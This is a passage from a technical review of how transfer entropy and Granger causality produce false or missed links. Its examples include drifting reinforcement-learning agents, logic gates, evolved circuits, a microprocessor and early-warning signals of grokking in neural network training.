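So X = 1 raises the predicted chance from 0.1 to 0.5, although neither series affects the other. This happens because X's value helps identify which half of the record a moment belongs to, and Y behaves differently in each half. The transfer entropy from X to Y is about 0.07 bits, and it is the same from Y to X because the two series are built alike. The false link appears only if both series change between the halves. If X had stayed a fair coin throughout, its value would not help identify the half.

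The usual surrogate test does not catch the error. Shuffling X over the whole record spreads its 1s evenly across both halves, so X no longer indicates which half a step belongs to, and the transfer entropy falls to almost zero. In a record of 200 steps, the unshuffled value of 0.07 bits would usually pass the test easily. The test correctly shows that the order of X's values matters for predicting Y, but it does not show whether X influences Y, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

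### Spurious regression

Econometricians found a similar problem. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of independent 50-step random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus fresh noise. When they regressed one walk on the other, the relationship was significant in a standard test at the 5% level about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the rate rose to 96%. With one explanatory variable, replacing each series with its step-to-step changes lowered the rate to 8%. They recommended this differencing for strongly autocorrelated series, but denied that it was a "universal sure-fire solution".

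Random walks differ from the coin example in two ways. First, a random walk wanders without a schedule, and each value is so close to the last that 50 observations carry much less information than the test assumes. In the coin example, successive values within each half are independent, and the false link comes from a change in the average of both series. Second, the random-walk regression left out Y's own past, which the prediction in the coin example uses, as a Granger test or transfer entropy does.

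In *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, Wu, You and Zou (2016) simulated pairs of independent series, each a straight upward trend plus independent noise. The standard regression found a relationship in every simulation, whether the series had 50 observations or 10,000. When only one series had a trend, the false-positive rate stayed near 5%. Adding time to the regression, which amounts to conditioning on time, also brought the rate down to about 5% when both series had trends. With strongly autocorrelated noise, adding time still left the rate above 40% in samples of 100, so they had to correct for the autocorrelation as well.

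Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés prove in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks* that a break in the average or trend of the series can make the Granger test indicate links that do not exist, even after differencing.

### Pairs assembled from separate runs

Agents that learn by trial and error change their behaviour by design, which makes false links between them likely. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how likely by training agents in two games. In the public goods game, each agent chooses in every round whether to cooperate, and sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round. In the congestion game, agents advance along a corridor, and their payoff depends on how many of them arrive together.

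The learners use tabular Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, updates it after each round, and usually picks the action with the highest value. Sometimes it explores by picking at random. Every choice is random at first, but the probability of a random choice shrinks by 0.05% per round until it reaches a floor of 2% at round 7,823. Each run lasts 12,000 rounds. In the public goods game, an agent starts by choosing each action about half the time and ends up choosing one of them in only about 1% of rounds.

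Papadopoulos and Psannis built a null control, meaning data in which the true influence is known to be zero, by pairing an agent from one run with an agent from another and lining up their actions round by round. The two agents never shared a game, so neither could have influenced the other. For each of 100 random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), they made six independent runs and drew 20 ordered pairs from them, which gave 2,000 pairs per game. They computed each pair's transfer entropy with one lag and tested it against 200 shuffles at the 5% level.

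On the full series, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 of 2,000 in the congestion game. Ignoring small values would not have solved the problem. In a subset of 400 public goods pairs, the false links had a median of 0.012 bits and a maximum of 0.018 bits, while 5% of the genuine links between agents that did play together were below 0.0075 bits. A cut-off high enough to remove every false link would have discarded 21.7% of the genuine ones.

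Long records make small effects significant, so Papadopoulos and Psannis cut each run into three windows of 4,000 rounds to rule out series length as the cause of the false positives. The false-positive rate was about 99% in the first window of both games. In the second, it was 6.6% in the public goods game and 8.1% in the congestion game.

Holding exploration at its 2% floor from the first round cut the false-positive rate on the full series from 100% to 23.5%. The remaining false positives probably come from learning, which also changes how an agent behaves. The rate stayed at 100% when agents started at different exploration rates or when each had its own rate of decline, so staggering the schedules to keep agents from changing in step does not help.

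The test also finds false links between series that involve no learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis generated random binary series whose probability of a 1 fell along the same curve, with no agents and no game, and the test again flagged every pair. With the probability held constant at the same overall average, it flagged 5.8% of pairs. When the probability rose in one series of each pair and fell in the other, the test again flagged every pair, because a rising series tracks the passage of time just as well as a falling one.

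### The remedies and how they work

Papadopoulos and Psannis tried several remedies on the same kind of unlinked pairs. Each rate in the table comes from 2,000 pairs, and a sound test should give about 5%.

| Treatment | Public goods game | Congestion game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Circular shift instead of shuffle | 100% | 98.2% |
| Dropping the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% |
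| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffling within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

A circular shift keeps X's internal order, but it moves X's early, variable phase to a part of the record where Y has already settled. Suppose the coins in the example run for only the first tenth of the record. The transfer entropy is then about 0.046 bits when the series are aligned and about 0.002 bits after most shifts, so the aligned value is far higher than most shifted values, just as it is with a full shuffle. The shift would work better if the coins ran for half the record, because moving X by half the record would also create a false dependence, of about 0.08 bits. The agents are more like the first case, since their exploration rate falls from 100% to 14% in the first third of a run.

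Dropping the first 8,000 rounds leaves a window in which exploration is constant. If the agents have also stopped learning, the remaining series are stationary and an ordinary shuffle is valid. This was roughly true in the public goods game, where 95.7% of the remaining series passed a standard stationarity test. The false-link rate there was 3.05%, which is below 5% only because the agents hardly vary by then. Artificial stationary series with the same frequencies gave a rate of 2.65%. In the congestion game, only 56.8% of the series passed the test, and seeds with more drifting series tended to produce more false links. The false-link rate in that game was higher after round 8,000 than in the 4,000 rounds before, so waiting longer did not help. Dropping the early rounds also discards two-thirds of the data.

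Conditioning on training time keeps all the data. Let Z(t) be the number of the block of time that contains step t. The quantity to estimate becomes

T(X→Y | Z) = H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), Z(t)) − H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), X(t), Z(t))

In the coin example, with the two halves as blocks, this is zero, because Z already shows which half a moment belongs to and X adds no further information. With a gradual decline, the blocks have to be short enough for behaviour to be nearly constant within each. Over a whole run, the exploration rate falls by 98%, and the false-positive rate on 200 public goods pairs was 100%. With eight equal blocks, exploration falls by 53% in the steepest block, and the false-positive rate was 12%. With 32 blocks, those figures were 17% and 6%. The figures in the table are for 32 blocks of 375 rounds.

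A test that conditions on time should shuffle X within each time block, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did. When they shuffled X across the whole series instead, the false-link rates dropped to 0.90% and 2.85%, which means the test had become too strict and would miss more real links. Conditioning on the actions of one or two agents from other runs, as a researcher used to multivariate Granger tests might try, left all 2,000 pairs significant, because a single noisy action is a poor guide to the stage of training.

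Shuffling within blocks of time also works without any conditioning. The researcher computes the ordinary transfer entropy and changes only the surrogates. In the coin example, the shuffle keeps X's first-half values in the first half, and the second half stays at 0. Each shuffled X still carries information about the time and still yields about 0.07 bits, so the real value no longer stands out. Only a link from one step to the next, which the shuffle destroys, could make the real value larger. The number of blocks hardly mattered above a minimum. On 200 pairs, eight blocks gave 16.5% false positives, while settings from 16 to 256 blocks gave 2.0% to 5.5%.

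Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend this block-wise shuffle, and it was the only one of the three main remedies to keep the rate near 5% in both games. They attribute the weaker result of conditioning in the congestion game to drift not caused by the exploration schedule. That can't be the whole explanation, because the block-wise shuffle used the same 32 blocks and was subject to the same drift.

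Differencing, the remedy Granger and Newbold recommended, gave 5.0% on 200 public goods pairs, but it changes the quantity estimated. Transfer entropy between differenced series measures whether a change in one agent's action helps to predict a change in the other's, rather than whether one agent's action helps to predict the other's action. Papadopoulos and Psannis prefer the remedies that stay closer to the original question.

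Differencing can also leave false links in place. In the coin example, the differenced series still vary in the first half and are always 0 in the second. When Y has just stayed the same, the chance that it changes next is 0.1 if X also stayed the same and 0.5 if X changed, which is the false link that differencing should have removed. Papadopoulos and Psannis argue that differencing succeeds because it removes the drift in the average. But they also found that the frequency of unchanged actions drifted strongly over the run. By the logic of the coin example, this drift alone should have produced false links, and it is unclear why it did not. Together with the proof by Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés, this makes the 5.0% a weak basis for relying on differencing elsewhere.

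Researchers who can repeat a run many times can avoid pooling over time by estimating the transfer entropy at each round across all the runs, then averaging over rounds. To make the surrogates, they shuffle which run supplies X, so every series keeps its own drift. This method flagged 1 of 30 pairs in the public goods game and 2 of 30 in the congestion game. Thirty pairs are too few to say whether it beats the less demanding remedies, and each test needed 30 to 50 runs.

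### How strong a real link must be

Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the remedies could find real links, since a test that never flags anything has no false positives. They took unlinked public goods pairs and, with probability c, replaced each of Y's actions with a copy of X's previous action. There is no link at c = 0, and Y copies X more often as c rises.

Without a remedy, the test flagged 100% of pairs at every value of c, including zero, so it could not show whether a link existed. At c = 0.04, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning on time 58.0%, and dropping the early rounds 48.5%. In the congestion game, shuffling within blocks again detected more links than conditioning on time, at 89.0% against 61.0%. These two methods can be compared fairly because both analyse the full series, whereas dropping the early rounds leaves a shorter record in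 which X varies less, so a copy of X carries less information.

When links were weaker, at c = 0.02 (one action in fifty is a copy), none of the three remedies found more than 40% of them in the public goods game, even with up to 12,000 rounds to analyse. A negative result therefore does not show that two agents are independent.

When two learners played the public goods game with three agents that followed fixed rules, dropping the early rounds let the test recover 593 of 600 real connections across the 100 seeds. These connections all ran through the public count of cooperators, which every agent sees, so the test may have detected that shared input rather than one agent's effect on another. But in the congestion game, with the early rounds dropped, the test flagged 12.5% of pairs that had played together, hardly more than the 11.8% of pairs that had never met.

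### Where the remedies fail

The public goods runs in the null control contained one learner and one agent that always defected, whereas the congestion runs contained four learners. To separate the effect of the game from the effect of the number of learners, Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the public goods control with four learners. All three main remedies failed, with false-positive rates of 8.20% after dropping the early rounds, 9.80% with the block-wise shuffle and 20.25% with conditioning. Most of the earlier difference between the two games had therefore come from the number of learners. Each learner adapts to others that are still adapting, so behaviour may keep shifting after exploration levels off, but the experiments do not establish why the remedies failed.

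The block-wise shuffle also fails when probabilities drift noticeably within a block. In artificial series whose probabilities moved up and down this quickly, its false-positive rate rose from 6.50% to 31.75%. The shuffle assumes that the order of values within a block is arbitrary, which was false in these series because of the drift.

Papadopoulos and Psannis designed an agent, here called a drifter, that ignores everything it observes and cooperates with a probability that declines on the same schedule as the learners' exploration. They put three drifters and two learners in one public goods game. Nothing can influence a drifter, so any link into one is false, which provides a null control within a single run. Without a remedy, the test flagged every pair of drifters and 93.83% of learner-to-drifter pairs. Both the block-wise shuffle and dropping the early rounds brought these rates close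 to 5%, though the shuffle can miss a real influence that is slow.

In the other direction the influence is real, because the learners see how many agents cooperated. Dropping the early rounds detected it in 57.50% of pairs, and the block-wise shuffle in 43.17%. Papadopoulos and Psannis explain that a drifter's behaviour is mostly a slow decline. The block-wise shuffle preserves this decline from block to block, so any influence that comes through the decline also appears in the surrogates and does not count as a link. This explains the block-wise shuffle's lower score, but not the score from dropping the early rounds, because the decline is over by round 8,000, where the shortened record begins. A researcher who expects one agent to shift another's behaviour gradually should not rely on the block-wise shuffle alone.

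### From small games to language-model agents

Any two records can produce false links if the behaviour in both changes over the period analysed. The error appeared in series that were not generated by agents. Papadopoulos and Psannis also found it with learners that use a neural network instead of the table, where the test flagged all 200 unlinked pairs. In a version of the public goods game with continuous contributions and a different estimator, the test flagged 39 of 40 unlinked pairs.

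Deployed language-model agents usually have fixed weights and no exploration schedule, but their behaviour can still change over time. A team of agents writing software may plan for the first hour and debug for the second, and may send fewer messages as it nears the end of the work. If a researcher sorts the messages into types and pools the whole log, one agent's "plan" messages will help to predict another's for the same reason that X = 1 predicted Y. However, the false-link rates near 100% came from agents whose exploration fell fifty-fold over 12,000 rounds, and a mild change in a short log might produce few false links or none.

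The remedies are less likely to carry over to conversations. Cutting a conversation of 200 messages into 32 blocks leaves about six messages per block, too few for a meaningful shuffle. Messages also fall into more types than the two actions in the games, which makes the estimates noisier. With no known schedule, the researcher also has to guess how quickly behaviour changes, and a wrong guess leads to the same failure seen with fast drift. In the continuous game, the block-wise shuffle flagged 4 of 40 unlinked pairs, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of either 5% or 20%.

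The null control is easier to transfer. A researcher can run the same task several times, pair an agent from one run with an agent from another, line up their messages by step, and calculate the share of pairs the test flags. If that share is far above 5%, a significant result between agents in the same run is poor evidence of influence.

A share near 5% suggests only that causes recurring at the same point in every run, such as the move from planning to debugging, are not producing false links. Pairing agents from separate runs cannot reveal a shared cause that occurs in only one run, such as a search result that misleads two agents. When the task can be run only once, the researcher could add an agent that posts messages on a fixed schedule and ignores all replies. Any link inferred from another agent to this one would be false, but its messages might change the behaviour of the agents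 that read them.

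## Tests on networks whose wiring is known

Pairing agents from separate runs shows how often a test reports links that don't exist, but not how often it misses real ones. To check both, a researcher needs a system whose connections are already known, such as a logic circuit, a simulated network of neurons or a computer chip. Neuroscientists have run most of these checks, to find out whether they could trust the methods they were using on brains.

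### Influence that takes two sources

Suppose an agent steps in whenever exactly one of two other agents objects. Let X and Y be 1 when the first and second agents object, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and suppose their values are independent fair coin flips at each step. Then the third agent's next action, Z, is the exclusive-or of X and Y.

X and Y together determine Z completely. But someone who knows only that X is 1 still can't predict Z, which will be 1 if Y is 0 and 0 if Y is 1, and both are equally likely. Z's own past doesn't help either. The uncertainty about Z is therefore 1 bit with or without X:

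T(X→Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

The same holds for Y, so an analysis of one pair at a time finds no links where there are two. Conditioning on Y changes the result. Y alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Z, while X and Y together leave none:

T(X→Z | Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

By symmetry, the transfer entropy from Y to Z given X is also 1 bit. James, Barnett and Crutchfield use this example in *Information Flows?* to extend their critique. The two conditional values add up to 2 bits, but Z has only 1 bit of entropy, so they can't be amounts that X and Y each sent to Z. This happens because conditioning on Y removes any information about Z that X and Y both carry and adds the information that only the two together carry. In the exclusive-or, all the information about Z is of this second kind. James and his co-authors conclude that a diagram in which every arrow joins one source to one target cannot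 represent such a system, and suggest diagrams in which a single link can join three or more variables.

A researcher who only wants to detect the influence can condition on the other source, but has to know which series that is. With 20 series, testing every pair of sources for every target takes 3,420 tests, compared with 380 when testing one source at a time, and would still miss a rule that combined three sources in the same way. PCMCI+ would miss the links too, because it first drops every candidate that shows no relation to the target on its own.

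However, a small bias in one input can make a link detectable. If Y equalled 1 in 60% of steps instead of half, the transfer entropy from X to Z would be about 0.03 bits, and a test on 200 steps would detect it roughly 70% of the time. The link from Y would stay hidden as long as X remained a fair coin.

### Evolved digital brains

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tried to find out how often such rules occur in a working circuit. They first calculated the transfer entropies for all 16 rules by which two binary inputs can set a binary output. The values are correct for the six rules that use one input or neither. For the exclusive-or and its opposite, the transfer entropy from each input is zero, so neither link is detected. For the other eight, which include AND and OR, both links are detected,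 but the transfer entropy is 0.31 bits from each input, and the total of 0.62 bits is 0.19 less than the output's entropy of 0.81 bits.

They then used simulated evolution to produce networks of 16 binary neurons joined by these rules, or logic gates. In the motion-detection task, a network had to tell from two neighbouring sensors, over two time steps, whether an object was moving one way, the other way or not at all. In the sound-localisation task, a sound reached two "ears" at slightly different times, and the network had to pick its direction from five options. Of 100 separate populations for each task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound localiser.

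Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every neuron in these circuits over all possible trials and computed the transfer entropy between every pair. They counted any value above zero as a link and compared these links with a map of influences worked out from the gates.

| Average result | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of unlinked pairs reported as linked | 6.4% | 15.0% |
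| Correct links per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

In both tasks, false links outnumbered correct ones. Most pairs of neurons in these circuits have no connection, so even a false-positive rate of 6.4% produces many false links. The conditions were also close to ideal, since the neurons had no noise, all of them were recorded, and each step depended only on the one before.

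Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the difference between the tasks to the gates. They removed each gate in turn to find which ones a circuit needed. By their calculation, the error in transfer entropy is at least 0.34 bits per needed gate in the sound circuits and 0.25 bits in the motion circuits. This can explain missed links, but the sound circuits had proportionally fewer missed links and more false ones. A gate that hides information doesn't explain why unconnected neurons should look connected. For the false links, they point to periodic signals, which can create accidental correlations and even make influence seem to run backwards.

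The inputs may also have contributed. The motion task used all 16 combinations of two sensors over two steps, so if each appeared equally often, one sensor's value gave no information about the other's next value. In the sound task, the same sound reached one ear and then the other, so the first sensor could help predict the second although no gate connected them. The sound would then be a hidden common cause outside the circuit, and recording every neuron would not remove it.

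### A network that makes decisions

*Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity* (Asadpour and Wong-Lin, 2024) tested the linear method on a model of how a brain chooses between left and right. The model has six units. Two accumulate evidence for the two sides, two trigger the movement, one inhibits the others and one tracks uncertainty. The units respond nonlinearly, and the network can settle into more than one stable state. The test for each pair of units conditioned on the past of the other four. Asadpour and Wong-Lin analysed short sliding windows to limit the effects of drift, and windows of 100 milliseconds were the most informative.

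No single analysis recovered the wiring. The links appeared only when the evidence for the two sides was nearly equal. Some appeared when Asadpour and Wong-Lin aligned the trials by the start of the stimulus, and others when they aligned them by the moment of decision. Correct and mistaken choices also gave different links. Combining these results recovered most of the original connections. The missing ones involved units that were barely active, and a unit that hardly varies can't improve a forecast of another. Easy choices may reveal less partly because one side wins before the rest of the network becomes very active.

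It is unclear how well the procedure would work on an unknown network. Combining several analyses keeps their false links along with their real ones. Asadpour and Wong-Lin could also check each result against the true diagram. Without it, a researcher would not know that easier choices and longer windows were causing the analyses to miss connections.

Most of the false links were indirect, so that if A affected B and B affected C, the test also drew an arrow from A to C. Conditioning on B should have removed that arrow, but a linear regression can include the right variable and still fail to account for it. In the first example of a hidden common cause, measuring Z solved the problem. Suppose instead that X and Y respond to the square of Z:

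X(t) = Z(t−1)² + e(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2)² + u(t)

If Z is normally distributed and all three sources of noise have variance 1, including X's past in the regression for Y cuts the error variance from 3 to about 1.67. Adding Z(t−2) to both regressions changes nothing, because Z is uncorrelated with its square. The false link from X to Y remains even though the record contains every variable. Adding Z(t−2)² would remove it, but the researcher would have to know to use the square.

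Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) says that a mismatch between the real dynamics and the statistical model is inevitable in practice. When the variables are also strongly correlated, the inferred network usually has too many connections. In strongly recurrent networks, where activity feeds back on itself, the error remains however much data is collected, even if every neuron is recorded, according to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020). The proposed remedy is a crude intervention: briefly suppress the network's activity and record it while it is far from its usual state.

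A more flexible forecasting model is another option. In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) simulated 160 networks of spiking neurons and compared the linear multivariate test with a transformer trained to forecast the neurons' activity. The two methods did about equally well on networks of 5 and 10 neurons, but the transformer was clearly better on networks of 20 and 40. Lu and colleagues suspect that nonlinear effects matter more in larger networks. The simulations recorded every neuron and gave each one independent random input, so the comparison does not show how well the transformer would perform if neurons shared a hidden common cause.

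Some recent tests are much easier. *InfantConnect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing infants' brain recordings, used a network of three nodes with a single link. Granger causality and transfer entropy both found the link, though Granger causality did worse when the relationship was nonlinear.

### A microprocessor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a larger system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip has 3,510 transistors and ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording used a reconstruction made with microscope images to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the simulation with standard neuroscience methods, including Granger causality.

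For the Granger analysis, they imitated brain recordings of the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode by summing the switching of transistors around five places on the chip and smoothing the result over time. Two were in the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three covered the status bits, which record facts such as whether a result was zero; part of the registers, which hold numbers in use; and part of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For each game, they took 100 one-millisecond stretches and tested every pair of places with 20 lags, conditioning on the other places.

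The analysis correctly identified that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording judged these links from their knowledge of the chip and did not calculate an error rate.

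In a later study of the same chip, *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) established the true links by intervention. They changed the state of one transistor at a time and noted which others behaved differently within half a clock cycle. In one period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a real link. The links also changed over time, although the wiring stayed the same. Disturbing one transistor affected much of the chip at one moment but very little at two earlier ones.

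Wang and Kording then tested each pair using only the undisturbed record. In Donkey Kong, the linear Granger test had an average AUROC of 0.81, but its average precision across possible cut-offs was 0.13, the same as for plain correlation, which doesn't use time order. The two scores differ so much because real links are rare. With 300 real links among 36,000 pairs, a test that found 80% of them and had a false-positive rate of 5% would produce 240 true positives and 1,785 false ones. These were pairwise tests, and conditioning on other transistors might have removed some of the errors.

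Wang and Kording got better results by training a transformer on pairs of transistors labelled with the results of the interventions. Its average precision was 0.48 on transistors it had not seen in training, and it did about as well on the other two games without further training. The labels let the transformer learn what real links in this chip look like in observational data, but this approach needs a large set of interventions on the same kind of system.

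### Correct links that do not explain the function

Even if the Granger analysis of the five regions had made no mistakes, its diagram would not show that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds two numbers and stores the result. An arrow from the registers to the accumulator does not show what passes between them or what the accumulator does with it. Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding the chip is the description that computer science students learn, and the analysis did not meet it even where its links were right.

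The logic gates show the same gap on a small scale. When the inputs are fair coin flips, an exclusive-or gate has the same transfer entropies as its opposite, which outputs 1 when the inputs match. A researcher could identify both connections correctly and measure their transfer entropies without error, yet still be unable to tell from those numbers which of the two gates it was. A table of the recorded inputs and outputs would show which, but for a region with hundreds of transistors, such a table would be too large to fill in or read.

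Interventions can correct a false arrow, but they don't supply the missing explanation either. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and found 186 that each stopped exactly one of the three games from starting when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need at that point. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, even though its effect on the game is real. The same misreading is possible with activation patching, which replaces an activation inside a running model. Jonas and Kording suggest experiments that make the chip repeat a single operation. They also suggest using theory to decide what to look for, since a researcher who already knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

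## Which measurements change first in a training run

A training run comes with no known map of its causes to check an analysis against, so researchers who want to know what drives learning often start with the order of events. Many of them study grokking, in which a network fits its training set early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. In the usual demonstration, a small transformer learns to add or multiply two numbers modulo a prime such as 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. It trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It may get nearly all the training pairs right within a few hundred steps but solve the test pairs only after several thousand.

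Researchers look for early signals of grokking because the usual logs show so little during the long wait before a network generalises. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to generalise or might never do so. A measurement that could distinguish these cases would save computing time and might also show what the network is learning.

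Papers on early signals make three different claims: that the signal comes before generalisation, that it predicts when generalisation will happen, and that it causes generalisation. To show that a signal comes first, a researcher only has to date both events in each run and measure the gap between them, called the lead time. A signal that predicts the timing must also come earlier in runs that generalise earlier, and it should be absent from runs that never generalise. Showing that the signal causes generalisation requires intervening on the signal itself.

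### Synchronised hidden units

The first version of *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (Sivasankar, 2026) made all three claims about agreement among a network's hidden units. The revised version keeps only the claim that this signal often comes first, and treats it as weak evidence.

When a network learns modular addition, the activation of a hidden unit tends to rise and fall in a wave as the answer goes from 0 up to the largest possible value. The number of complete waves is the unit's frequency. Sivasankar measures how many units share a frequency:

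1. Run the network on every possible pair and average each unit's activation over all the pairs with the same answer.
2. Find the strongest frequency in each unit's averages.
3. Take the share of units that have the most common frequency, and rescale it so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all units agree.

With 97 possible answers there are 48 frequencies, so chance agreement is about 2%. If half of the units agreed, the score would be (0.5 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.49.

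For multiplication, the waves appear only when the answers are in a different order. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so sorting the answers by exponent makes multiplication look like addition. The revised study covers multiplication with three primes and six tasks in which the network learns to combine elements of a small mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each group has its own equivalent of frequencies.

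Sivasankar trained 20 networks with different random seeds on each of the nine tasks and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Of the 180 runs, 179 grokked, meaning test accuracy passed 95%. Under the stricter of two rules, a network counted as synchronised once its score had stayed above 0.50 for 500 steps.

Synchronisation came before grokking by an average of 1,960 steps for multiplication modulo 59, 1,237 steps for modulo 97 and 405 steps for modulo 113. For the group with 72 elements, the average lead was only 275 steps, and synchronisation came first in 10 of 20 runs, as expected by chance. That count also depended heavily on the scoring rule. It was 6 under an earlier rule that split one frequency into two, 17 after a correction, and 10 once the score had to hold for 500 steps.

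The networks had also fitted their training sets before grokking in all 179 runs. In every task, this memorisation preceded grokking by a wider average margin than synchronisation did. As Sivasankar notes, any quantity that changes while the network fits its training set will change before grokking. Training loss and training accuracy are two such quantities.

Synchronisation time was also only weakly related to grokking time. Within each task, Sivasankar ranked the runs by when they synchronised and by when they grokked, then pooled the ranks from all the tasks. The correlation was 0.18, so one ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. A permutation test gave p = 0.02, which suggests the relationship is real, but it seems too weak to be useful. The correlations within individual tasks ranged from −0.16 to 0.53.

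Using synchronisation to forecast grokking could even make the forecast less accurate. For multiplication modulo 113, the grokking step had a standard deviation of 289 steps across seeds, while the gap between synchronisation and grokking had a standard deviation of 1,124 steps. Always guessing the average grokking step would therefore have given smaller errors than adding the average gap to the synchronisation step. The gap varied more than the grokking step in eight of the nine tasks. One possible reason is that the gap depends on how quickly weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removes the memorised solution. A measure of agreement between units does not track that process.

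### What the revision withdraws

The first version studied nine runs of modular addition. The synchronisation score crossed its threshold before grokking in all nine, by 500 to 3,000 steps and 1,722 on average. Sivasankar lists these faults in it:

- The causal claim rested on an experiment that changed the weight decay after the units had synchronised. Nothing in it changed the synchronisation itself.
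- The paper called the score the earliest available predictor, although memorisation comes earlier and the score predicts grokking time poorly.
- The significance test was empty. It shuffled the strongest frequencies among the units, which cannot change how many units share the most common one, so every shuffle gave the same score.
- For multiplication, the analysis averaged activations over pairs with the same sum, when it should have used pairs with the same product. The signal then appeared late, and the paper took this as evidence that the precursor was specific to addition.
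- For the rearrangements of five objects, the paper reported six runs in which its score led grokking and an ordinary frequency analysis did not. In one of them, the ordinary analysis led too.
- Some numbers were inconsistent, such as synchronisation steps that differed between tables for the same run. A reader pointed this out.

The revised version relies on none of the addition results. It replaces the empty shuffle with scores from 200 untrained networks per task. For multiplication modulo 97, 5% of untrained networks score above 0.24, while the corresponding level for pure random noise is 0.02. Comparing with noise would therefore have made many untrained networks look organised.

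One result does not depend on the lead over grokking. For multiplication, in 59 of 60 networks, the score crossed its threshold earlier when the answers were sorted by exponent than when they were in natural or random order. Memorisation cannot explain this difference, because all the scores come from the same activations. But the result is about when an observer can see the structure, and Sivasankar makes no causal claim from it.

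### One run supplies one transition

The correlation within each task is computed from about 20 observations, although the runs contain thousands of steps. Each run groks once, so it gives one synchronisation step, one grokking step and one gap between them. Saving checkpoints more often would date these events more precisely but would not add more of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay in the same way, as one number per seed, and trains ten seeds at each model size.

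A Granger test within a single run counts every step as an observation. If one measurement jumps just before test accuracy does, and both otherwise change little, the test can produce a tiny p-value from a single coincidence in time. More runs are needed to show whether the order recurs.

Conclusions from one seed often fail to replicate in this field. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent discoveries from single runs, including that training on a GPU suppresses grokking. All three disappeared with ten or more seeds per condition.

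Running more seeds does not help if the comparison is wrong. The first version of the synchronisation study applied a sign test to its nine positive leads and got p = 0.004. That test rejects the hypothesis that synchronisation is as likely to come after grokking as before it, but memorisation also comes before grokking and would have passed the same test.

Combining runs with different settings can also introduce a common cause. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports a measure of the curvature of the loss that rises 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Across 43 runs, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 300, the lead time closely followed a power law in the grokking time (R² = 0.97). But the learning rate affects both times, because a low rate slows most of what happens in training, so memorisation might well show a similar pattern.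 To find out whether the curvature predicts which seed will grok first, a researcher would have to hold the learning rate fixed, much as Sivasankar ranked runs within each task.

### Which signals work as forecasts

Another signal does better at fixed settings. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how far apart a network places examples with different answers, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. It uses only examples held out of training and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before grokking every time, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250).

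The times listed for the eight runs give a rank correlation of about 0.89 between when the alarm went off and when the network grokked. The grokking step had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, and waiting for the alarm roughly halved that uncertainty. Synchronisation had a similar average lead on the same arithmetic in a somewhat larger network, but its rank correlation with grokking was −0.08, so lead time alone would not have distinguished the two signals. Eight runs of one task is a small sample, and because all eight grokked, they provide no evidence of how often the alarm would go off in runs that never grok.

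Golwala also tracked a smoothed version of the gradient, which gave a signal about 2,000 steps before grokking in three of the eight runs. In the other five, the signal came up to 6,500 steps late. A researcher who happened to train only the three seeds with early signals would have reported a consistent early warning.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) included runs that never grokked, and its measure rose in some of them too. On one set of 16 runs, the alarm never went off, so it raised no false alarms but missed all five transitions. The lead time before grokking was 1,068 steps among alarms that counted as correct, but 574 steps among all alarms in runs that grokked. The interval for the second figure extends to 226 steps after grokking.

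*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It claims to forecast when a capability will emerge in individual seeds, with a known false-alarm rate and calibrated intervals, which should contain the true step as often as stated. It criticises earlier work on a set of warning indicators for reporting neither false alarms nor lead times, and says that one of its own indicators failed a confirmatory retest.

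### A collapse that comes before everything

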